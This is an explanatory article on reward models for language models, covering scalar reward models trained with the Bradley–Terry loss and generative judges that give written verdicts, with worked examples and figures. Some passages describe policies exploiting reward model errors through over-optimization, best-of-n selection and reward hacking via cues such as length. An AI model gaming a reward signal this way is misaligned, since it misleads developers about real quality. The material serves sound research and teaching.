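# Discriminative and Generative Reward Models for Scoring Language Model Responses

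## What reward models are for and how they are tested

A reward model assesses how good a response to a prompt is. Developers use these assessments to choose among responses and to train other models to write better ones. Most reward models are themselves language models, and they come in two kinds. A discriminative reward model outputs a single number for each response. A generative judge writes its assessment in words, often after reasoning and often using written criteria.

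A program can score some responses without a reward model, by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running code against its tests. This requires a solution or tests to begin with, as Liu, Xu and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), and most requests have neither. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues looked at the prompts that customers of the AI company OpenAI had sent to its models. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which have no answer key, and only about 18% asked for classification or the answer to a question.

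An older workaround was to have a person write one good answer and count how many words a response shares with it. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, works this way. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with people's choices between two summaries. ROUGE matched the human choice about 57% of the time for summaries from ordinary models and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from the paper's best models. Developers want a person's opinion of every response, but collecting that many opinions is impractical. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore ruled out asking a human at every step and trained a model to predict what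 the human would answer.

### Preference pairs

The usual data for that prediction are preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and the user might want to check. The person who asked preferred the second answer.

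Asking people to compare pairs of responses has advantages over asking them to write ideal answers or give marks out of ten. Writing an ideal answer is slow, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there may be no single right answer. Giving marks is quicker, but Christiano's team found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. People can also produce many comparisons at once by ranking several responses. Ouyang's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

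The labels are noisy, though. Pairs of Ouyang's labelers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, even though all of them had passed a screening test. A model trained on such labels therefore learns from a fair number that another competent person would have reversed.

### Training and selecting with a reward model

The best-known use of preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model under training is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever maps a situation to an action. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. Ouyang and colleagues worked in three steps:

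1. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked responses from the team's models on about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict their preferences.
3. The policy wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

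No human labels anything in the third step, and that is where the saving lies.

Training a policy against a reward model can also make its responses worse. The reward model has learned from a limited range of responses, and training moves the policy toward whatever scores well, including responses outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model to different degrees and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but harder training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This is an example of over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising while quality by an independent measure stalls or falls. The standard precaution is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as.

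A reward model can also improve responses without any training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes this as standard practice wherever no program can check the answers. Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) includes a test on grade-school maths problems with known answers, which allows the reward model's score to be compared with real accuracy. As n grew, the score of the selected response kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell, because with enough responses to choose from, some wrong ones will score high.

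In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In RLHF, once the penalty for moving away from the starting model is fixed, every reward function has one best policy. Conversely, a policy's probabilities determine the reward function it would be best for, up to a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore trains the policy directly. It raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the policy's implied reward puts in the wrong order. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as ordinary RLHF in controlling sentiment, in summarization and in dialogue, and it is much simpler to run.

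DPO has not made reward models redundant. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that its preference pairs are fixed in advance and are not updated as the policy changes. The pairs also still need labels, and if a language model provides them, it is acting as a reward model.

### One question, two kinds of reward model

Take the South African question again, with "Jacob Zuma" as response A and the longer Ramaphosa answer as response B.

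A discriminative reward model scores each response separately. A program joins the question and response A into one text and feeds it to the model, which returns a number. It then does the same with response B. If A gets −1.2 and B gets 2.3, to use invented numbers, B wins because its score is higher. The model's output doesn't show whether B won because it named the right man, ended with a polite caution, or was longer. A preference for length is a real possibility. Stiennon's team had people edit summaries to improve them. When the improved version was shorter, humans picked it 76% of the time, while the larger reward model picked it only 63% of the time.

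With a generative judge, the program puts everything into one prompt. The usual contents, as laid out in *Reward Auditor* (2025), are fixed instructions, the user's question and both responses. The judge then writes something like "Assistant A names a former president. Assistant B names the current one and suggests checking", followed by the letter B in a format that the instructions prescribe. The program reads off the letter. (It can also read off the probability that the judge gave to that letter, which makes a finer score.)

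An answer-only judge outputs just a verdict, while a thinking judge writes out its reasoning first. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test for judges, includes both kinds. One of its judges only names the better response, and another writes its own answer to the question and analyses both responses before deciding. Both are pairwise judges, meaning they compare two responses. A pointwise judge reads one response at a time and grades it, for instance from 1 to 10.

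A person can check written reasoning for mistakes, but can't do this with a bare score such as 2.3. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the language model GPT-4 judged two answers to a math problem about book prices. One answer was $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 worked out the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared that answer correct. The right total is $280, which GPT-4 gave when the researchers asked it the question alone, so the judge had copied a wrong answer from the text it was grading. Anyone who reads the verdict can find the mistake by checking the addition.

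The instructions to a judge may contain a rubric: written criteria that tell it what to reward and how to weigh it. A rubric for the South African question could be this short:

1. The response names the person who holds the office now. A response that fails here loses, whatever its other merits.
2. If the answer may have changed recently, the response mentions it.
3. Between responses that are equal on the first two points, the shorter one wins.

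Under this rubric, B wins on the first line. If that line is removed, B should still win on the second. If both are removed, "Jacob Zuma" wins for brevity, even though the responses are the same. Zheng's judges used a looser rubric, an unweighted list of qualities (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail). Liu, Xu and colleagues think rubrics are valuable mainly because they make unstated standards explicit. The main danger they see is that a rubric may leave out something important, in which case the judge's reasoning can be fluent and still lead to the wrong score. A discriminative model normally gets no rubric. It learns its criteria from labelers' choices during training, and changing them usually means training on new pairs.

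In reward modelling, "discriminative" and "generative" describe only the form of the output, which is a number for a discriminative model and text for a generative one. The terms have different meanings in statistics, where a discriminative model estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x, and a generative model estimates p(x,y), the probability of the input and the label together. By the statistical definition, a generative judge that reads a question and two responses and outputs "B" is discriminative, because it estimates the probability of a verdict given the text. Liu, Xu and colleagues class the implied reward of a policy trained with DPO as discriminative because it is a number, even though the policy itself generates text.

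Learned scalar rewards came before generative judges. Christiano and colleagues had people compare video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 human comparisons. People preferred their model's summaries to those from a model ten times its size that had only imitated human examples. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to the whole range of requests that customers send, producing InstructGPT. Labelers preferred responses from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Generative judges began to spread a year later, when Zheng and colleagues showed that GPT-4, given only a prompt, agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.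 Since then, researchers have trained models specifically as judges. In *RightDiff* (2026), for example, the judge lists the differences between two responses, derives a rubric from them, assesses each criterion and only then decides.

### Pairwise accuracy

To test a reward model, researchers take preference pairs from outside its training data and count how often it picks the labelled winner. That share is its pairwise accuracy. A pairwise judge names its pick directly. For a discriminative model, the response with the higher score counts as the pick, which is how *JudgeBench* handles it, so both kinds can take the same test. Here is the arithmetic on five invented pairs:

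| Pair | Score of labelled winner | Score of labelled loser | Correct pick? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.9 | yes |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | no |
| 5 | 4.0 | −3.0 | yes |

Four correct out of five is an accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy does not depend on the size of the gap between scores, so pair 2, decided by a tenth of a point, counts as much as pair 5, decided by seven points. It also does not matter that the winner in pair 3 scored below the loser in pair 4, since they answer different prompts. Sriraman and Block argue that a measure of this kind suits best-of-n, because multiplying every score by ten does not change which response is selected and so should not change the measure of the reward model's error. They add that if people only supply comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists for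 the scores to match.

How good an accuracy figure is depends on where the labels came from. Ouyang's reward models picked the response that labelers preferred 72.4% of the time for labelers whose choices they had trained on and 69.6% of the time for other labelers. Those figures are close to the rate at which labelers agreed with each other, about 73%. An accuracy of 72% would be poor on pairs where one answer is provably right.

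Agreement rates also depend on how ties are counted. In Zheng's often-quoted result, which excludes ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. When ties are included, and GPT-4's verdict counts as a tie whenever it changes with the order of the responses, these figures drop to 66% and 63%. Either way, GPT-4 agrees with the experts about as often as they agree with each other, but comparing the 85% with a figure from a test that counts ties would be misleading.

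Liu, Xu and colleagues warn that accuracy on pairs may not predict how well a reward model does its actual job. Best-of-n with a large n depends on the few highest-scoring responses, and a handful of errors there can do damage that would barely show up in average accuracy over ordinary pairs. Reinforcement learning depends on the scores themselves as well as their order. *RRC* (2026) compared a discriminative and a generative reward model built on the same small Llama model and trained on the same preference pairs. The generative one was much better at ranking responses, but when its scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning, the improvement was marginal.

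## How a discriminative reward model turns a response into a number

A discriminative reward model is a language model with a different last layer. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides a language model into two parts. The backbone takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden vector, at each token. The unembedding matrix converts a hidden vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, which sets the probabilities for the next token. The discriminative reward model keeps the backbone but replaces the matrix with a single row of weights, called the scalar head, so it outputs one number.

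Scoring a response takes four steps:

1. A program joins the prompt x and the response y into one text and splits it into tokens.
2. The backbone processes the text and produces a hidden vector at every token.
3. The program keeps only the vector at the last token. In this kind of model each vector depends only on the text up to its own position, so the last one is the only one that can reflect the whole response.
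4. The scalar head multiplies each number in that vector by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is the score, r(x,y).

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. Response a gives times for soft and hard yolks, and response b is just "Ten minutes". Real hidden vectors are long (4,096 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter reward model that *reward-lens* (2026) examines), but three invented numbers are enough to show the arithmetic:

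| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the head | 1.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 | |
| Response a | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 2.1 |
| Response b | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.7 |

Training adjusts the head, and usually the whole backbone as well, until the scores fit the labels. Nobody assigns meanings such as accuracy or tone to individual numbers in advance.

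Developers usually start from a model that already follows instructions. Ouyang and colleagues took a model trained to imitate their contractors' responses and replaced its unembedding layer with a head that outputs a single number. Their largest policy had 175 billion parameters, but they used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly to save computation and partly because training one that large could be unstable. Larger reward models have since become practical. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) puts the same kind of head on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

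### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Preference pairs contain no scores, only winners, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace to the ranking of sports teams. Each team has a strength, and its chance of winning a match is its own strength divided by the sum of both. A team of strength 4 beats a team of strength 1 four times out of five. If the score r is the logarithm of the strength, the same rule becomes

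P(a beats b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For the egg answers, the gap is 2.1 − 0.7 = 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80, so the model predicts that a person would choose response a about 80% of the time.

Training then compares this prediction with the label. If the labeler did choose a, the loss is −log σ(r_a − r_b), or −log 0.80, which is about 0.22 (the logarithm is the natural one). If the labeler chose b, the two scores change places in the formula and the loss is much higher:

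| Winner's score minus loser's | Predicted probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1.4 | 0.20 | 1.62 |
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each training step changes the weights slightly to lower the average loss, which pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's. The push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, so it is four times as strong when the winner scores 1.4 below the loser as when it scores 1.4 above.

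When labelers disagree, the average loss is lowest at a finite score gap. If 73 of 100 labelers prefer response a, that gap is about 1.0, because σ(1.0) is about 0.73. The gap therefore measures how consistently people prefer one response rather than how much better it is, so a small improvement that everybody notices produces a large gap.

When the training data ranks several responses to each prompt, how the comparisons are grouped also matters. Ouyang's team first shuffled all the comparisons together, and the reward model overfitted after one pass through them. The team then processed all comparisons from the same prompt at once. This stopped the overfitting and took less compute, since the model runs only once per response, and nine runs are enough for all 36 comparisons among nine responses.

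A preference dataset has far fewer comparisons per competitor than a sports league. Sun and colleagues point to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, which had rated 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons, so each model had played more than 26,000 matches on average. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little to estimate a separate strength for each response. The reward model instead computes the score from features that many responses share, much as an analyst might predict a new team's strength from its players and budget. What it learns from one pair therefore carries over to responses with similar features, including ones that nobody has labelled. In the egg example, the gap of 1.4 is the head's weights applied to the difference between the two hidden vectors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model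 training as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, on reward differences.

The formula also makes assumptions about people. In Sun and colleagues' version, every response has one true value, each labeler perceives that value with some personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. A normal distribution would give a different but very similar formula. A more serious restriction is that a single scale must account for all the preferences. If people prefer a to b 80% of the time and b to c 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires them to prefer a to c 94% of the time. If they prefer c to a, no scores can reproduce their choices. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores can reproduce a set of preferences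 if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Training will produce scores even when the data violate this condition, and those scores can rank some responses in the opposite order from the one people would choose on careful reflection. Hou, Niu and colleagues report in *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) that the developers of the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM dealt with the problem by deleting cyclic preferences from their data.

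### Why zero has no meaning

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If a model added 100 to both egg answers, they would score 102.1 and 100.7. The gap would still be 1.4, the probability 0.80 and the loss 0.22. More generally, let c(x) be any constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt x but may vary between prompts. Then

[r(x,a) + c(x)] − [r(x,b) + c(x)] = r(x,a) − r(x,b).

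The constant cancels, so the loss is the same for every choice of c(x). Zero is therefore not a pass mark, and a negative score doesn't indicate a bad response. Scores for different prompts also can't be compared without a further assumption. If the better egg answer scores 2.1 and an answer to a tax question scores 3.0, another model with the same loss could score them in the opposite order. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly notes that if comparisons in the training data never connect two subject areas, the data provide no basis for comparing scores between them.

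Pairwise accuracy and best-of-n sampling only compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant doesn't affect them. It matters when developers combine several reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined several models' scores, for example by taking the median or the minimum, to guard against the errors of any single model. Suppose one model gives the egg answers 2.1 and 0.7, and a second gives them 12 and 14. The minimum is 2.1 for a and 0.7 for b, so the second model's preference for b has no effect, only because its scores happen to be higher. To fix this, the team added a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls the midpoint of every pair toward zero. This makes scores comparable across models but not across prompts, since the penalty pulls a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones toward the same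 midpoint.

Reinforcement learning mixes many prompts, so the offsets c(x) can cause problems. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by the same amount so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero, but this left the differences between prompts unchanged. Hou and colleagues found that scores varied widely both within and between tasks, and concluded that a high score did not reliably indicate a good response unless the prompt and task were taken into account. They therefore subtracted the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which removes c(x).

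Training on ratings prevents the scores from shifting by an arbitrary constant. If a labeler rates a response 4 out of 5 and the loss is the squared difference between the score and the rating, then adding 100 to an accurate score greatly increases the loss.

Still, the offsets of a trained model are not random. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled the responses to 378 prompts, with four human-rated responses each, and used each of six reward models to select the best 30% of the pool. The sets selected by raw score had mean helpfulness between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with an expected 2.83 for random selection. Subtracting each prompt's offset, estimated from twelve separately generated responses, lowered the mean for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops were for models trained on preference pairs, with a loss that does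 not constrain the offsets. A likely explanation is that good answers to different prompts share features. The head would then reward those features on every prompt, so prompts with better answers would get higher scores.

This makes raw scores useful for filtering a dataset, but they have no fixed meaning. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the data kept 46 to 60% of those in a related dataset. Some of that difference may be due to better responses in the second dataset, but the scores alone don't show how much.

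### Several attributes, or a distribution over scores

Some discriminative models predict more than one number. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that converting ratings into a preference label discards information. For example, a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Their model, ArmoRM, learns from the ratings directly. Its head has 19 rows of weights instead of one, and each row predicts a rating for one attribute, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. The backbone came from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and stayed frozen, so they could fit the new head with ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

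Ranking responses still requires a single score, and how much each attribute should count depends on the request. Safety should matter a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and little when it asks for help with algebra. ArmoRM therefore has a second small network, the gating network, which reads the hidden vector at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 weights that add up to one. Most of the raw attribute ratings rose with length, so the model subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one. The developers chose each multiple so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings.

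The gating network learns from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, computed on scores multiplied by a learned factor that starts at 100. That factor helps explain why *reward-lens* measured native scores of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for a Skywork model. A gap of 0.05 can be large for ArmoRM. Users can see how much each attribute contributed to a score, so they would notice if most of it came from length. They can't add a twentieth attribute just by describing it, because the model needs ratings to learn each one.

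Other designs replace the single score with a distribution. An ordinary head always gives the same response the same score and doesn't indicate whether the training data support it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the quality of a response as a random variable. The Bradley–Terry model is then the special case in which the difference in quality between two responses follows a logistic distribution centred on the difference between their scores.

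*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes the features as well as the head. The backbone's hidden vector sets the parameters of probability distributions over a set of non-negative factors, and the head receives these factors instead of the vector. Training encourages most factors to stay near zero for any one response. The head's weights are also random and non-negative, and the score is the sum of each factor times its weight. Because both are random, repeated draws give a range of scores for the same response, and a wide range indicates uncertainty. Training still uses the Bradley–Terry probability, plus a penalty that keeps the distributions close to a sparse starting assumption. This is meant to make the few remaining factors capture real quality and to remove accidental cues such as length or phrasing, which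 would leave a policy with fewer errors to exploit.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 was built

The most successful recent models have simpler heads than these. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) used a single scalar head and the plain Bradley–Terry loss, and concentrated on the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million.

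In the first of two stages, a language model annotated each pair with the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators then checked a portion of the pairs under a protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have code executed to see whether it worked. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The team used these human-verified pairs to test the reward model and pairs labelled by language models to train it.

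This stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. In each round, the team looked for human-verified pairs on which the current reward model did badly, and retrieved similar unlabelled pairs to train it on. They retrieved eight new pairs for each pair the model got wrong, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, for each pair it got right with probability p. For example, they retrieved two new pairs when the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.80. The team then labelled the new pairs using votes from several language models, whose prompts included similar human-verified pairs as examples.

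The second stage was automated. The best reward model from the first stage checked the labels of the remaining public pairs, and language models judged the pairs where its scores contradicted the label. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check, which about 5 million pairs passed without new labelling.

The team trained reward models on seven backbones with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using texts of up to 16,000 tokens. Each training step used 10,240 examples, which took about 35% less computation than steps of 256 and didn't change the final quality. For an eighth, experimental model, the team swapped the winners and losers in discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data. This model scored even higher.

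Experiments with parts of the process suggest that checking the pairs mattered more than the number of pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs failed to improve on the starting model. In a test of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on how the annotators worked. It was 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also had the generated guidelines and other notes, and 3.2 when they followed the full protocol, which included search engines and other tools.

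### What the design fixes in advance

The Skywork annotators had a written guideline for every pair, but the finished reward model gets only the prompt and the response, so the guidelines could influence it only through the labels. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same input for discriminative models in general. A user can paste a rubric into the prompt, and the score would probably change. But a model trained only to score plain conversations has not been trained to use the rubric as a grading instruction.

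Scoring also takes little compute, because it needs only a single forward pass (one run of the text through the network). The model scores each response alone, so the score can't depend on which response came first. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) confirm this advantage for the reward models they tested in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*. But the model can't work through a long calculation in writing before it scores the answer, so any checking has to happen inside that one pass.

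The model also gives no reasons, and its training data usually contain none. A label records which response won but not why, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) emphasizes, so the model has to infer the criteria from patterns across many pairs. If longer responses usually win, the model can learn to reward length. Hou and colleagues tried to remove this pattern before training. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two responses, then balanced each group so that the longer response won as often as it lost and length no longer predicted the winner. This method works only for biases that developers have already thought of and can measure.

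The labeling criteria can also be wrong for the purpose, even when labelers apply them carefully. Ouyang's team told labelers producing the training data to put helpfulness first when a user asked for something potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, the team told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because it really cared about those. A developer using a generative judge could try to fix such a mismatch by editing the rubric, but a discriminative model would normally need new labels.

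## How a generative judge reaches a verdict and how the verdict becomes a score

A generative judge keeps the unembedding matrix that a discriminative reward model removes. It reads a prompt and predicts the next token like any other language model, so its verdict is a word, a letter or a written grade. A program then converts the verdict into a number, using a method that depends on the kind of verdict the prompt specifies.

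### What the judge reads and writes

The simplest prompt asks a yes-or-no question about one response. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a model to read a maths problem and a proposed solution and then answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" In one of their examples, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 and two other services for $10 each, with 20% off those two. The proposed solution counts only one of the two and concludes that Tim saves $42. The judge goes through the solution step by step, works out that the pair costs $16 rather than $8, and ends with "No". (Tim saves $34.)

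A pointwise judge can also give a grade. The judge in *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) scores a response from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. When its developers tried finer steps, such as tenths of a point, the scores often departed from the evidence in the written evaluation.

For GRAM, Wang and colleagues prompt the model to compare two responses on quality, relevance and clarity, and to return "A" if the first is better and "B" if the second is. The judge in *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) can reason before it chooses. In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One assistant answers "Dolphin and shark" and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The trained judge writes that the second answer has more detail but that the user asked for two species. It ends with "A", which a program can easily find. Other pairwise judges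 also rate how much better the winner is. One version in *Think-RM* (2025) outputs a number from −3 to 3, excluding zero, so it can't declare a tie.

With a checklist, the prompt contains a rubric and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The judge can mark the whole rubric in one call or, as in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), receive one criterion per call.

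For the question about boiling an egg, the forms look like this:

| Form | What the prompt contains | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, yes or no | The question, one response, "Is the answer correct?" | Yes |
| Pointwise, graded | The question, one response, a scale from 0 to 10 | 7.5 |
| Pairwise | The question, both responses, "Which is better?" | A |
| Checklist | The question, one response, three criteria | pass, fail, pass |

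A thinking judge writes its reasoning before any of these outputs.

### From a verdict token to a score

If a judge outputs "Yes" for six of ten candidate solutions, a program cannot use those verdicts to choose among the six. But just before the judge writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities contain more information than the verdict alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the probability of "Yes" as the score, so a solution with 0.97 ranks above one with 0.62.

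Some of the probability may go to tokens that are not verdicts at all, such as a line break. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) corrects for this by counting only the verdict tokens:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has probability 0.72, "No" has 0.08 and everything else shares the remaining 0.20, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. If a verdict can take several forms, such as "Yes" and "yes", the program first adds up their probabilities. Xie and colleagues apply the sigmoid function to log P(Yes) − log P(No), which gives the same score, since σ(log 0.72 − log 0.08) = σ(log 9) = 0.90.

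For a graded verdict, the program can average the possible grades, weighting each by its probability. Suppose a judge assigns grade 7 a probability of 0.6 for each of two responses, with the remaining 0.4 on grade 8 for the first response and on grade 6 for the second. Taking the most likely grade gives both responses a 7, while the weighted averages are 7.4 and 6.6.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared a judge's average grade with its most likely grade across four judges and several kinds of prompt. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, mostly because it broke ties. On RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs, GPT-4o's most likely grades were tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages picked the labelled winner on 72% of those. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, 35% of pairs were tied, and the averages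 picked the labelled winner on 69% of those.

This method requires access to the token probabilities, which some providers don't give. The commercial service examined in *Auditing the Judge* returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. A developer without any probabilities can run the judge several times and count the verdicts. Mahan and colleagues did this with 32 runs per pair.

### Judging both orders

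A pairwise judge may favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. This is position bias, and the usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and average the probabilities. For response a, the formula is

score(a) = [P("A" when a comes first) + P("B" when a comes second)] / 2.

Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.83 when response a comes first. With the order reversed, "B" stands for response a, and the judge gives it 0.61. The average is (0.83 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.72. If coming first adds a fixed amount to a response's probability, here 0.11, and coming second subtracts the same amount, the average cancels the bias exactly. Wang and colleagues also use this formula to score a single response, by comparing it in both orders with a reference response written by a language model.

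Averaging helps even when the two verdicts contradict each other. If the probabilities for response a are 0.90 and 0.30, the judge picks a in one order and b in the other. Comparing only the two verdicts gives a tie, while the average of 0.60 favours a. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, which could answer that one response was better, equal or worse. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first.

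How often the order of the responses changes the verdict varies greatly between judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) ran four judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. GPT-OSS-120b contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times on 24% of the pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first position's overall win rate was from 50%. Across 21 judges, the gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 points for Qwen 3 8B. This second measure can hide inconsistency, because a judge that favors the first response on some pairs and the second on others can contradict itself often and still have a win rate of 50%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in the 2026 language-model judges it tested.

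*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had judges compare texts whose relative quality was already known from human ratings, and found that verdicts changed with the order of the texts mostly when the two were close in quality. Contradictions do the least harm there, because an average near 0.5 fairly describes such a pair. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements, so developers who use a strong judge may decide that it isn't worthwhile.

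### Scoring a rubric

A checklist produces several marks, which a program has to combine. The usual formula, as given in *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), is a weighted average:

score = Σ w_k a_k / Σ w_k.

Here a_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the weight of that criterion. A rubric for the egg question could have three criteria:

1. The response gives separate times for soft and hard yolks (weight 3).
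2. It says whether the egg goes into cold or boiling water (weight 2).
3. It contains nothing that the user doesn't need (weight 1).

Response a passes the first criterion, fails the second and passes the third, so its score is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 4/6, about 0.67. Response b, "Ten minutes", passes only the third and scores 1/6, about 0.17. Each response gets its own score, as with a discriminative model, but anyone can see which criteria produced it.

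Pass and fail marks often cause ties. Responses with the same marks get the same score, and different marks can add up to the same total. Under the egg rubric, a response that meets only the first criterion gets 3/6, and so does one that meets only the second and third. Jiang and colleagues therefore replace each mark with P(true) − P(false), the difference between the judge's probabilities for the two possible marks. Suppose these differences are 0.9, −0.2 and 0.7 for response a. The score is then (2.7 − 0.4 + 0.7) / 6 = 0.50, on a scale that now runs from −1 to 1. Another response with the same marks but differences of 0.5, −0.9 and 0.7 gets 0.07, because the judge was less sure that it met the first criterion, which has the most weight, and surer that it failed the second.

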